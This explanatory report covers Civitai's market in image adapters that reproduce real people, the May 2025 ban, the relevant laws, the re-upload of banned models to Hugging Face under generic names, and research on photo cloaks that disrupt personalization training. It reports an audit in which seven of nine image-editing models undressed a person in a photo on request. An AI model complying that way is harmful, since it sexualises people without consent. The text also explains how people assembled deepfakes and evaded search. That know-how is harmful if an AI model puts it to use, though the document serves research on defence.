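Speechify, OpenAI and YouTube can ask whose face or voice they are handling because they receive a sample at enrolment. On Civitai, a website for sharing image models, people exchange models that somebody has already trained. For two and a half years the site hosted adapters that reproduce particular people, most of them women, and in May 2025 it banned all such adapters.

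### A market in finished copies

Different people usually make, host and use an adapter. One person collects photos of an actress, for example, and trains the adapter, often on a home computer. That person uploads the file to a host, which displays it with sample pictures. Other people download it, add it to a base model and generate whatever they like, and the actress takes no part in any of these steps.

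A consent check at enrolment cannot control the sharing of models of real people, because someone who trains a model at home does not submit the photos to any service, and the people who download it never handle them. The host receives a file of weights. To find out whom it depicts, the host has to run the model or rely on the file's name, tags and sample pictures. Running the model may not help if the host does not know the rare word that makes it generate the person.

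Civitai also offers training on its own servers. In that case it does receive the photos, so it could run the kind of check that voice services use.

Civitai went online in late 2022 and is based in Boise, Idaho. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) identifies its main novelty as an easy web page for each model, with large sample pictures, ratings, likes and comments. People who could not train a model themselves could choose one there as they would a video on YouTube. By November 2024 the site had about three million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*.

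### How many models, and of whom

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) measured the trade from each model's metadata (its name, tags, dates and download count). They first collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". These 34,439 models were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Nearly all were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, and 80% carried the LoRA tag.

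They then checked a smaller set of 15,349 models by hand. The models were on Civitai and Hugging Face, a much larger general-purpose host, and belonged to two popular families of image model, Stable Diffusion and Flux. The set excluded models that few people downloaded.

| Host | Models checked | Models of real people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,191 | 1,884 | 18% |
| Hugging Face | 5,158 | 197 | 4% |

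In this smaller set, 96% of the models of real people depicted women. That percentage does not come from the full 34,439, most of which had no gender tag. Among the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two groups. Those hundred accounted for about 1.4 million downloads, nearly a tenth of the total.

Many of the women were not famous in the usual sense. Uploaders had given 1,165 of the "Celebrity" models an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

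The study also reports that making a model can take as few as 20 images and 15 minutes. Hawkins and colleagues did not test this because, for ethical reasons, they did not use any of the models. They took the number of images from uploaders' descriptions and a guide on Civitai, and the time from a video tutorial. Both figures are plausible, given that DreamBooth needed only three to five photos.

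A small group of users uploaded many of the "Celebrity" models. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded any, about half had uploaded only one, while one user had uploaded 975. Tips came to about $1,500 in total, or four cents per model, so few uploaders can have done it for the tips. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts could slow the supply by banning the most active uploaders.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached almost the same total by a different method. They used Civitai's own "person of interest" flag, which marked 33,804 adapters in January 2025, about 15% of the site's adapters. They then used three language models to identify the person each adapter depicted from its file names and tags, and kept a result only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were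 the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers were the second largest among women. The method leaves out private individuals because a language model can only recognise people with a public record.

Neither study could count the images people made, and one download might lead to thousands or none. Sexual use is also hard to estimate from metadata. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude", and they had reason to avoid explicit tags because Civitai banned sexual images of real people.

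### Paying for a particular person

In late 2023 Civitai added "bounties", which let users offer a reward for a model or picture they wanted. Users paid in Buzz, the site's virtual currency, which cost a dollar per thousand. Soon after the launch, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and that at least one was for a private person with no significant presence online.

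Ghosh and colleagues collected the 4,847 publicly visible requests from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA. To find requests for real people, they had a language model read the title and description of each request, along with the sample pictures if these were not explicit. One researcher then reviewed everything the model flagged.

Of all the requests, 323 (6.7%) were confirmed to be for real people. Women were the subjects of 289 and men of 31. The true total may be higher, because the researcher did not look for requests that the language model missed, and for explicit requests the model was given only the text.

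Civitai had a safeguard for these requests, a notice telling users that the request involved a real person, that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were allowed, and that the person or their lawyer could ask Civitai to remove the request. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the 299 requests without explicit sample pictures, but on only 58.3% of the 24 requests with them. Ten of those 24 lacked the notice, too few to estimate the gap precisely. Still, it was missing more often from the requests that could harm the person most. Even with a notice on every page, the person would have had to find the request themselves, because the process did not include contacting them.

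In three cases, the requester claimed to be the person depicted. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Civitai had no way to check any of these claims.

### The rule against sexual images

Before May 2025, Civitai allowed models of real people but prohibited depicting them in a "mature or suggestive context". It also stated in its policy that everyone had the right to their own likeness, and offered a way to request removal.

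The rule covered what appeared on the site, but most of the harm happened elsewhere. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how users downloaded a model of a person and a model of a sexual act, both of which Civitai allowed, and combined them on their own or rented computers. The resulting images broke Civitai's rules, but users posted them to pornography sites, social media and the messaging service Telegram, so Civitai never saw them.

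After 404 Media's reporting, OctoML, which supplied computing power for Civitai's image generator, began to block requests for nudity. 404 Media found that the filter worked on a simple test prompt, but Civitai told users it was looking for another provider. A filter on the site also could not affect pictures that people made at home.

Civitai's rule against realistic depictions of minors worked better than its rule on adults, which applied only to the pictures and not to the models. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce realistic depictions of minors, and Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. A host can therefore keep out some kinds of model if it checks uploads and bans the models themselves.

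Civitai banned new requests for real people in August 2024, nine months before it banned models of them. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests persisted after the change, and that explicit and non-explicit ones were still on the site when they wrote up their results, after the full ban. They could not see how Civitai moderated requests internally, so the reason is unclear. Civitai may have applied the rule only to new requests, or it may have missed some.

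### Payment companies and the full ban

In early May 2025, Civitai's card payment processor demanded changes. Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money with it.

These concessions did not satisfy the processor, which cut the site off later that month. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that from 23 May users would no longer be able to use a card to buy Buzz or start a membership.

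Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced that the site would remove every model and image of a real person. The ban covered public figures and private individuals, and harmless pictures as well as sexual ones. It also covered fan art of a character if the actor's face was recognisable, such as Harrison Ford's as Indiana Jones. Uploaders would have a short time to retrieve their files.

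Civitai said it needed the change "to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to complete it within the week. It also cited new laws, naming the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed three days before, and the European Union's AI Act.

Pressure from the payment companies was probably decisive. They set the deadline, and neither law required such a broad ban. Civitai had also defended models of real people for years, through repeated press investigations, and said in the announcement that it had not made the decision lightly. A payment processor can impose conditions on a site much faster than a legislature can, but it acts in its own commercial interest and does not have to publish its rules, hear objections or distinguish a sexual deepfake from a caricature of a politician.

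The total ban is at least easier to apply than the old rule. Moderators only have to decide whether a model depicts a real person, and no longer have to guess how somebody will use it. For a film star, a name or a face match can be enough to decide. Maiberg doubts that automated systems could recognise models of people who are not well known. ElevenLabs' blocklist also misses lesser-known people.

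The ban also removed models whose subjects had agreed to them. Someone who had trained an adapter on their own face could no longer share it on Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the subject's consent on any of the model pages they examined, so the ban probably removed few such models.

### What the laws require

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including deepfakes, of minors or of adults who have not consented. It also requires websites and apps that host users' content to set up a procedure for removing such images on request (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2025, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*). Platforms had one year to do this, until 19 May 2026, and must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the criminal part as aimed at the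 people who post images, not at the platforms.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty concerns images, and an adapter is a file of numbers. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained* notes that the Act regulates visual content and that a platform needs to consider its position if users can create, store or share intimate images through it. On that reading, a host would have to take down an explicit sample picture on a model's page if the woman in it asked, but could leave the model online. The duty also starts only when someone makes a request, so it helps people who know that an image exists.

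The EU's AI Act was also a weak reason for banning the models. Its rules on synthetic media mainly require the makers of generators to mark the output so that others can identify it as artificial. Other European rules go further:

- A 2024 directive on violence against women obliges member states to make it a crime to produce a sexual deepfake of someone and then make it public.
- In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, and on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The planned start was 2 December 2026, but the Council of the EU had yet to adopt the ban when Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, described it in July.

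The second measure comes closest to covering models themselves. Its effect on adapters, which are small add-on files, would depend on whether regulators count them as AI systems and whether they hold the maker, the host or both responsible.

In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* pointed out that neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes, though both had banned sharing the images. Prosecutors have continued to pursue the images. In September 2026, Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg seized 12 websites that showed sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026).

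### Where the deleted models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the announcement, according to data that Wagner and Cetinic gave to 404 Media. That figure fits the earlier counts. Users were uploading almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month in December 2024, and five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000.

Some users had begun saving the models in early May, when the first restrictions suggested a ban was coming. Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The files had generic names, so searching there for a celebrity's name would not find them. The users kept an index on a separate website.

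About one in ten deleted models had therefore reappeared on a single host within two months. The proportion that still existed somewhere must be higher, because people had downloaded the "Celebrity" models almost 15 million times before the ban. Wagner and Cetinic observe that the new policy could not affect files on users' own machines, in private channels or on other sites.

The ban made the models harder to get. Civitai removed many sooner than the archivists had expected, and one archivist told Maiberg that thousands could not be backed up. A prolific member of a Telegram channel devoted to sexual deepfakes complained of being badly affected. Casual users lost the most convenient source, which had a search function, sample pictures and reviews. Committed users could still join the archive or train a new adapter. No later study has repeated the counts, so it is unknown whether people now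 make fewer sexual deepfakes with adapters.

Hugging Face could have found the re-uploaded files without looking at what they depicted. Civitai identifies each file by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and the researchers' list included the fingerprint of every deleted model. A host that compared uploads with the list would have caught exact copies, even renamed ones, but not altered files or new models of the same people. Since October 2026, Civitai has protected its contributors in a similar way by refusing copies of another creator's model, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026).

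### What Hugging Face did

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and interpretations differ on whether the models broke its rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause of its content policy that forbids content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, and conclude that every model of an identifiable person they found there probably violated it. Some months later, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly prohibited models of real people. It cited bans on unlawful or deceptive content and on sexual content created without consent, but pointed out that people can use such models in other ways.

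Transformer found models whose names or descriptions openly advertised pornographic images of named celebrities. It also found one that appeared to break the policy's rule on minors and had been online for almost five months. Hugging Face spokesperson Brigitte Tousignant replied that the team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. After Transformer sent the models' addresses, Hugging Face removed some but left others online, and it did not ban the few accounts that had uploaded most of the models.

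This moderation relies on complaints, which puts the work on the people least likely to know that a model exists. A woman whose likeness is in a file called "Test model" has no way to find it, so she can't report it. Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models of many kinds in July 2026, so checking every upload by hand would be impractical. But most of the archive came from a handful of users, and reviewing their accounts would have been a small job.

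### Tools that need no adapter

In July 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published an audit of Hugging Face's "Spaces", small applications that run a model in the browser. Many Spaces edit photos that users upload. Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to read the code of the most popular Spaces that generate images or video. Only 3% checked the output, and none checked the user's request or photo. When they asked nine leading image-editing models to undress a person in an AI-generated photo, seven complied.

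To measure demand, the researchers also put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. They collected 1,081 different requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photo. Women made up 95% of the people targeted, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

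The percentages may not hold for Hugging Face as a whole. A language model sorted the requests and staff checked only a sample. People refused by mainstream services may also gather at lesser-known ones. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. It is also unclear how many of the photos showed real people.

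Recognisable people featured in only 3.6% of the requests, whereas most of the people with adapters on Civitai were public figures. The likely reason for the difference is that training an adapter takes a set of photos, which are easier to find for an actress than for a classmate, while an editing model needs only one. As editing models improve, fewer abusers will need an adapter, and a ban on sharing adapters will protect fewer people. A host can still act against editing models, but it has to check what they produce, because there is no model of the victim to remove.

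According to a WIRED story reposted by jitendra.co, Hugging Face did not respond to questions about its moderation after the audit. The story also reports that Transformer had found tools on the company's platform for making nude deepfakes of prominent politicians.

### The consent check that Civitai promised

When Civitai announced the ban, it said it was working with industry partners on "consent-verification standards", which might allow models of real people to return. No such check appears in the release notes that Releasebot collected from late October to 20 November 2026, a year and a half later. The notes show that the market has otherwise grown and that bounties are still running. Users can train adapters on the site with several new models, or hire a creator to make an adapter, with Civitai holding the payment until the user accepts the work.

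A consent check would be harder to build for adapters than for voices. Asking the uploader to declare that the subject agreed would again be self-attestation. Hawkins and colleagues propose that hosts should demand evidence of consent before they publish a model. A host could ask the subject for a live selfie video and compare the face with pictures generated by the adapter. This identity-matching gate would fail if the uploader supplied a false subject or if the test pictures did not bring out the likeness.

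Withdrawing permission is a bigger problem, because anyone who downloads an adapter keeps it. A person who agrees to its publication cannot later stop its use or know beforehand what strangers will make with it. A host could avoid this by letting people generate pictures on its site without downloading the file. It would then control each use but would need to filter every picture. OpenAI had this control with Sora, whose users could revoke permission because the copy of their likeness stayed on OpenAI's servers.

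## Anti-DreamBooth: altering photos so that training on them fails

Consent checks don't affect someone who trains an adapter at home, but a cloak, an alteration meant to make training on a photo fail, can, because it is already in the photos that person downloads. Le and colleagues designed Anti-DreamBooth, a cloak against DreamBooth, in 2023.

### Earlier cloaks

Researchers had already designed cloaks against other uses of pictures.

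*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) protects people from face recognition by changing their photos so that each photo's embedding moves towards a different person's. It was a response to Clearview AI, a company that had collected more than three billion photos from the internet and trained a system to recognise the people in them. A recogniser trained on the altered photos learns the wrong features, and then misidentifies the person in an unaltered picture, such as one from a street camera. This worked more than 95% of the time in tests. However, Fawkes only has to make a recogniser give the wrong name, whereas protection against DreamBooth has to stop an image model from drawing the person's face.

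PhotoGuard protects a single picture from AI editing. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) used an editing model to turn a photo of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. When they cloaked the photo first, the edits looked unrealistic. The editing model does not train on the photo, so its weights stay the same and the defender has a fixed target. DreamBooth trains the model on the cloaked photos, so they affect how its weights change.

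*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) protects an artist's style by altering artworks so that a model trained on them learns a different style. It interferes with training, as a face cloak must, but it can succeed by steering the model towards good pictures in the wrong style. Le and colleagues tried a similar approach with faces, pulling the model towards one chosen target picture, and it gave almost no protection. They had more success making the model's errors as large as possible.

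### One optimization inside another

Let E(w, x) be the first term of the DreamBooth loss, the average error that a network with weights w makes when it estimates the noise in photo x. Let D(w, x) be the whole loss. The person has n photos, x₁ to xₙ, and δᵢ is the change that the cloak makes to photo i.

The abuser has only the cloaked photos and trains on them. Training finds the weights

w* = the w that minimises D(w, x₁ + δ₁) + … + D(w, xₙ + δₙ)

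The defender chooses the changes that

maximise E(w*, x₁) + … + E(w*, xₙ)

while keeping every number in every δᵢ between −η and η. The abuser's formula contains the cloaked photos, but the defender's contains the true ones, because the aim is a model that does badly on the real face.

The limit η keeps the changes hard to see. A digital photo usually stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. If η is 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each number separately, so a cloak can alter the whole picture as long as no number changes by more than 8.

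The two optimizations are nested because w* depends on the changes. To judge a cloak, the defender has to know which model the abuser would get by training on it, and that model changes with every adjustment to the cloak. Le and colleagues needed 15 minutes to train one model on a data-centre processor, so improving a cloak fifty times and retraining after each improvement would take twelve and a half hours.

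Even that would not show how to improve the cloak. Four photos of 512 by 512 pixels contain more than three million numbers, and the program must work out whether to raise or lower each one. To calculate this exactly, it would have to trace the effect of each number through a thousand training steps. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), who developed a later cloak called *MetaCloak*, point out that the record of those steps would not fit on most current machines.

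### Two approximations

Le and colleagues avoided the full calculation by using a surrogate model in place of the abuser's unknown model. Their simpler method trains DreamBooth once on other, uncloaked photos of the person and keeps this surrogate fixed. It then searches for the changes that make the surrogate's error on the cloaked photos as large as possible. The calculation is no longer nested because the surrogate's weights do not depend on the cloak.

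The program finds the changes in small steps. At each step it calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the photo would increase the model's error, and moves the number a fixed amount in that direction. If this takes the number beyond the limit, the program puts it back at the limit. With a limit of 8 either side of the original value and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 120 and always moves upwards goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then stays at 128.

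The weakness of a fixed surrogate is that it learned the face from clean photos, whereas the abuser's model will learn it from cloaked ones. Le and colleagues' other method therefore trains the surrogate in alternation with the cloak:

1. The program copies the surrogate and trains the copy briefly on the clean reference photos.
2. It uses the copy to adjust the cloak, in the same small steps as before.
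3. It trains the original surrogate briefly on the newly cloaked photos, and returns to the first step.

After fifty rounds, the surrogate's training more closely resembles the abuser's. This method took five minutes on the data-centre processor, compared with two for the fixed surrogate.

Both methods take a shortcut by increasing the error on the cloaked photos, not directly on the true face. The reason this also spoils the abuser's model is less certain. Liu and colleagues attribute the effect of such cloaks to the model fitting the meaningless patterns in the photos too closely and forming false associations. It may then connect the rare word with the patterns as well as with the person.

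### What the experiments found

Le and colleagues used photos of 50 people from each of two public face collections, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. They divided each person's twelve photos into three groups of four. They cloaked one group, used another as clean reference photos for the surrogate, and kept the third for a test that mixed cloaked and clean photos. After training DreamBooth on a person's photos, they generated 30 pictures for each prompt.

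Anti-DreamBooth reports how often a face detector found no face in the generated pictures. When the detector did find a face, the paper compares the face's embedding with the average embedding of the person's clean photos, and a higher score means a closer match. It also scores the quality of the face and of the whole picture separately. The table shows results for pictures generated with the same caption as in training.

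| Photo collection | Protection | No face found | Face match | Face quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | None | 7% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGGFace2 | Fixed surrogate | 56% | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| VGGFace2 | Alternating surrogate | 63% | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| CelebA-HQ | None | 10% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| CelebA-HQ | Fixed surrogate | 34% | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| CelebA-HQ | Alternating surrogate | 31% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The cloak did well on VGGFace2. The face-match score of 0.33 covers only the 37% of pictures in which the detector found a face.

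On CelebA-HQ, about seven in ten generated pictures still showed a face, and their match to the person fell by much less. The fixed surrogate did slightly better there than the alternating one. Le and colleagues suggest that CelebA-HQ photos are more alike in pose and quality, which weakens the combined effect of their cloaks. If that is right, someone whose public photos are all similar studio portraits may get less protection than someone with varied snapshots.

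The cloak also has to work on prompts that the abuser did not use in training. When Le and colleagues asked for a portrait in different words, the cloak raised the share of generated pictures without a face from 21% to 76% on VGGFace2. It made little difference on CelebA-HQ, where the share rose from 26% to 34% and the match score fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

In the Anti-DreamBooth study, 40 people also looked at six pictures from each VGGFace2 model. Without a cloak, they judged an average of 4.72 of the six to be good quality and 3.70 to show the right person. With the cloak, these figures fell to 0.42 and 1.16. The cloak made nearly all the pictures unconvincing as fakes, but participants still recognised the person in about one in five. Someone could still use a distorted picture to humiliate a woman who is recognisable in it.

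The cloak works better when it is allowed to change the photos more, but larger changes are easier to see. Le and colleagues used a default limit of 0.05 on their program's pixel scale. At a limit of 0.01, 8% of VGGFace2 pictures had no face, about the same as with no cloak. At a limit of 0.15, that share rose to 80% and the match score fell to 0.15. CelebA-HQ photos needed a limit of 0.10 to reach 73%.

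### When the defender guesses wrong

The main results assume that the defender knows which base model, rare word and caption the abuser will use. Le and colleagues argue that this is realistic because people often keep the defaults that come with the DreamBooth code. They also tested cases where the defender guesses wrong.

The cloak worked almost as well when the abuser used a different version of the base model. With the cloak computed against version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, a popular public image model, and the abuser using version 2.1, 62% of VGGFace2 pictures had no face and the match was 0.31. Computing the cloak against three versions raised the share of pictures with no face to 70%. However, every model in these tests belonged to the Stable Diffusion family. The models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues later counted also included some built on Flux, a different family.

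Using a different rare word mattered more. It cut the share of pictures without a face from 63% to 34%, although the match stayed low, at 0.30. When the abuser trained with a differently worded caption and used the same wording to generate pictures, 49% had no face and the match was 0.37. When the abuser instead generated pictures with the wording the defender had expected, almost all of them showed a clear face, but the match was only 0.15, so the face was somebody else's.

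The person training the model may also use a different personalization method. Against LoRA, the cloak raised the share of images without a face from 6% to 64% and lowered the match from 0.52 to 0.23. This matters because most of the celebrity models on Civitai were LoRA adapters. Le and colleagues also tested Textual Inversion, which learns a new word for the person without changing the image model. With that method, the cloak lowered the match from 0.50 to 0.12.

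Anti-DreamBooth also tests cloaked photos on Astria, a commercial service that trains personalized models and does not reveal its full method. The resulting pictures were visibly damaged, but the test covered only two people, and the paper gives sample pictures without measurements.

### Clean photos that are already online

Le and colleagues also tested mixed sets, replacing some of the four cloaked training photos with clean ones.

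| Cloaked photos | Clean photos | VGGFace2: no face | VGGFace2: match | CelebA-HQ: no face | CelebA-HQ: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 63% | 0.33 | 31% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.43 | 26% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.53 | 19% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.61 | 13% | 0.65 |
| 0 | 4 | 7% | 0.63 | 10% | 0.68 |

Anti-DreamBooth describes the defence as still effective when half of the photos are cloaked, which is generous. On VGGFace2, cloaking every photo lowered the face-match score by 0.30, while cloaking half lowered it by 0.10. With one photo in four cloaked, the model learned the face almost as well as with none cloaked.

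Other kinds of cloak seem to tolerate uncloaked pictures better. When only a quarter of an artist's work had a Glaze cloak, 87% of the artists surveyed still rated the protection a success. Fawkes kept its success rate above 80% when half of the training photos were uncloaked, but only with a decoy identity in the recogniser's data. An abuser who trains a model of one person has no reason to include a decoy. These studies use different measures, so the comparison is rough, but a face cloak appears to need to cover nearly all of the training photos.

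Few people can do that, because they rarely control every picture of themselves. Shan and colleagues advised Fawkes users to remove their name tags from group photos and to use privacy laws to have old pictures taken down. In *PersGuard*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) criticise later face cloaks for assuming that all the abuser's photos are cloaked, since clean pictures are often easy to find online.

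Ben Zhao, one of the developers of Fawkes, was more optimistic. According to the University of Chicago's computer science department, he argued that a person's cloaked photos would in time outnumber their older, uncloaked ones. This argument has some force against a company that collects every picture it can find, but much less against someone who needs only four. If a woman had cloaked 90% of her public photos and an abuser picked four at random, there would be a 66% chance that all four were cloaked (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If she had cloaked 75%, the chance would be 32%. An abuser who deliberately chose older photos would be more likely to get uncloaked ones.

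Le and colleagues propose that social networks cloak all uploads, with the support of lawmakers. That would protect people who have never heard of cloaking, including in pictures their friends post. It would not protect photos already in circulation. The networks would also have to pay for the computing and persuade users to accept slightly altered pictures. *BlurGuard* (2025), a cloak against AI editing, also cannot protect a picture once a clean copy becomes public. Its developers suggest that safeguards in the editing models, such as refusing access to unverified users, could prevent abuse at the source.

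### Improved cloaks

#### SimAC: using the right noise levels

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *SimAC*, found that much of Anti-DreamBooth's computation was wasted. It picked noise levels at random when calculating how to change the photo, and at high levels the calculation gave almost no guidance. This is because the network receives a mixture, xₜ = a·x₀ + b·ε, where x₀ is the photo and ε is the noise. At high noise levels a is close to zero, so the photo contributes little to the mixture, and a small change to the photo contributes even less. If a is 0.1, a change of 8 in a pixel value shrinks to 0.8.

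SimAC therefore searches for useful levels first. It tries five levels, discards the range around the one that gives the weakest guidance, and repeats this until a short range remains. It also aims to disturb the network layers that handle fine texture, because small pixel changes mostly affect texture. With these changes, the cloak needed about 20 rounds of computing to match what Anti-DreamBooth achieved in 50.

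Wang and colleagues compared the two on CelebA-HQ with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The figures below are for pictures generated with the training caption. Custom Diffusion personalizes a model by training only the parts of the network that connect the text with the picture.

| Abuser's method | Anti-DreamBooth: no face | Anti-DreamBooth: match | SimAC: no face | SimAC: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
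| DreamBooth | 77% | 0.28 | 87% | 0.31 |
| LoRA | 45% | 0.30 | 83% | 0.19 |
| Custom Diffusion | 6% | 0.60 | 86% | 0.27 |

The gain was small against DreamBooth, where the match was slightly worse, and large against the other two methods. But the gain did not carry over to every prompt. When the researchers asked for a portrait in different words, a face still appeared with SimAC in 53% of the LoRA pictures and 82% of the Custom Diffusion ones.

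Anti-DreamBooth also did much better in this test than in Le and colleagues' own CelebA-HQ experiment, where 31% of pictures had no face. The generous limit on pixel changes probably explains much of the difference, since it lets a pixel of value 120 become anything from 104 to 136.

The choice of surrogate also seems to matter more in Wang and colleagues' results than in Le and colleagues' tests. When Wang and colleagues computed a cloak against Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the abuser used version 1.4, nearly every picture generated with the training caption lacked a face. With the differently worded portrait prompt, only 21% did, compared with 97% when the versions matched.

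#### MetaCloak: several surrogates and damaged photos

MetaCloak addresses two other weaknesses. It argues that step 1 of the alternating method, which trains on clean photos, makes the surrogate less like an abuser's model, which is trained only on cloaked ones. MetaCloak drops this step and uses five surrogates, each at a different stage of training, so that the cloak does not depend too heavily on one model. It also applies random changes such as blurring and cropping to the photos while computing the cloak, to find one that survives them. MetaCloak takes about three hours on a graphics processor, compared with five minutes for Anti-DreamBooth.

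Liu and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 11 out of 255 and scored the generated pictures by how confident a face detector was that they contained a face. After mild processing of the VGGFace2 photos, the score was 0.88 for Anti-DreamBooth and 0.43 for MetaCloak, compared with 0.90 for uncloaked photos. When they removed parts of the method in turn, they found that the random changes accounted for more of the improvement than the additional surrogates.

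Liu and colleagues also uploaded photos to Replicate, a commercial training service. With full DreamBooth training, the cloak reduced the score from 98.9% to 21.8%. It was less effective against LoRA training. They suspect this is because LoRA changes fewer weights and so is less likely to overfit to the cloak's patterns. If so, LoRA, the most popular way of sharing models of real people, is also one of the harder ones to disrupt.

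#### High-Frequency Anti-DreamBooth: a stronger change at the edges

Onikubo and Matsui (2024), in *High-Frequency Anti-DreamBooth*, also wanted a cloak that was harder to remove. Their program finds the edges in a photo, such as the outlines of the eyes or hair, and makes a strong change there and a weak one everywhere else. People are less likely to notice changes in detailed areas.

In the main test, the edges made up 3% of the picture. Each edge pixel could change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel with a value of 120 out of 255 could become anything from 0 to 247. Other pixels could change by up to 0.01. The total change was about the same as for an Anti-DreamBooth cloak with a limit of 0.02.

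After an attempt to remove the cloaks, models trained on photos with the new cloak produced sample pictures with unnatural patterns on the faces, while the samples for Anti-DreamBooth looked clean. However, the standard measures showed no significant difference between the two. Onikubo and Matsui think these measures detect severe damage but not whether a picture looks real. They may be right, but that leaves the sample pictures as the only evidence that the new cloak survives removal better. A study with human judges, like the one by Le and colleagues, could have settled the question. The new cloak's noise can also be noticeable close up.

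#### Smaller budgets, and cloaks that trigger a refusal

Many of these results rely on budgets large enough to risk visible damage. In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested cloaks with a budget of only 4 in 255 against a combination of LoRA and DreamBooth. Without a cloak, 0.5% of the CelebA-HQ pictures had no face. With four earlier cloaks, the figure was between 0% and 8%, and one of them even raised the face match from 0.69 to 0.76. Xu and colleagues propose a cloak that concentrates on the middle of the network, which represents a picture's broad content, and report that it outperforms the earlier ones.

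All these cloaks need a surrogate whose weights are public, but companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their image editors secret. *MIRAGE* (2026) instead alters a photo so that the service's moderation filter wrongly flags it as forbidden material and the service refuses to edit it, whatever the user asks for. This worked in more than 88% of tests on several commercial editors. It doesn't protect against someone who trains a model at home, where there is no such filter, and a company could retrain its filter to ignore the change.

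### Can people use a face cloak in 2026?

Fawkes has the best-documented public use of any face cloak, though it does not target image generators. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that it is still a free download for Windows, Mac and Linux, but that its developers last updated it in May 2022. By then people had downloaded it more than 840,000 times, and the developers have not published a newer figure. Downloads do not show how many people still use it. Perhaps few do, because it has no mobile version and users have to move each photo to a computer to cloak it before posting.

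In early 2021, Fawkes's developers found signs that Microsoft's face-recognition service had adapted to its cloaks, and they released a fix. The program has had no fixes since 2022, and according to BGR, it is unclear whether it still works against newer AI tools.

Cloaking tools for art are better maintained. The University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade* offers version 2.2 of Glaze, which supports recent graphics processors, and an earlier update made the tool more resistant to a new attack. Nightshade, which corrupts models trained on artists' work without permission, had almost a million downloads, according to Fu. Artists have a professional reason to cloak every picture they publish, which most people who post holiday photos lack.

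Anti-DreamBooth, SimAC and MetaCloak are available as research code. Users have to install the code, have access to a powerful graphics processor and, for some of the methods, supply additional clean photos of themselves. It is not known how many people use these cloaks on their own photos, but these requirements probably keep the number small.

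## Tests of photo cloaks after ordinary and deliberate processing

In their main tests, Le and colleagues trained models on cloaked photos without processing the photos further. But photos on the internet rarely stay unchanged. Social networks compress and shrink them on upload, and an abuser can process them to remove the cloak. Researchers use "purification" for any processing that weakens or removes the cloak, even unintentionally.

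### Why the defender is at a disadvantage

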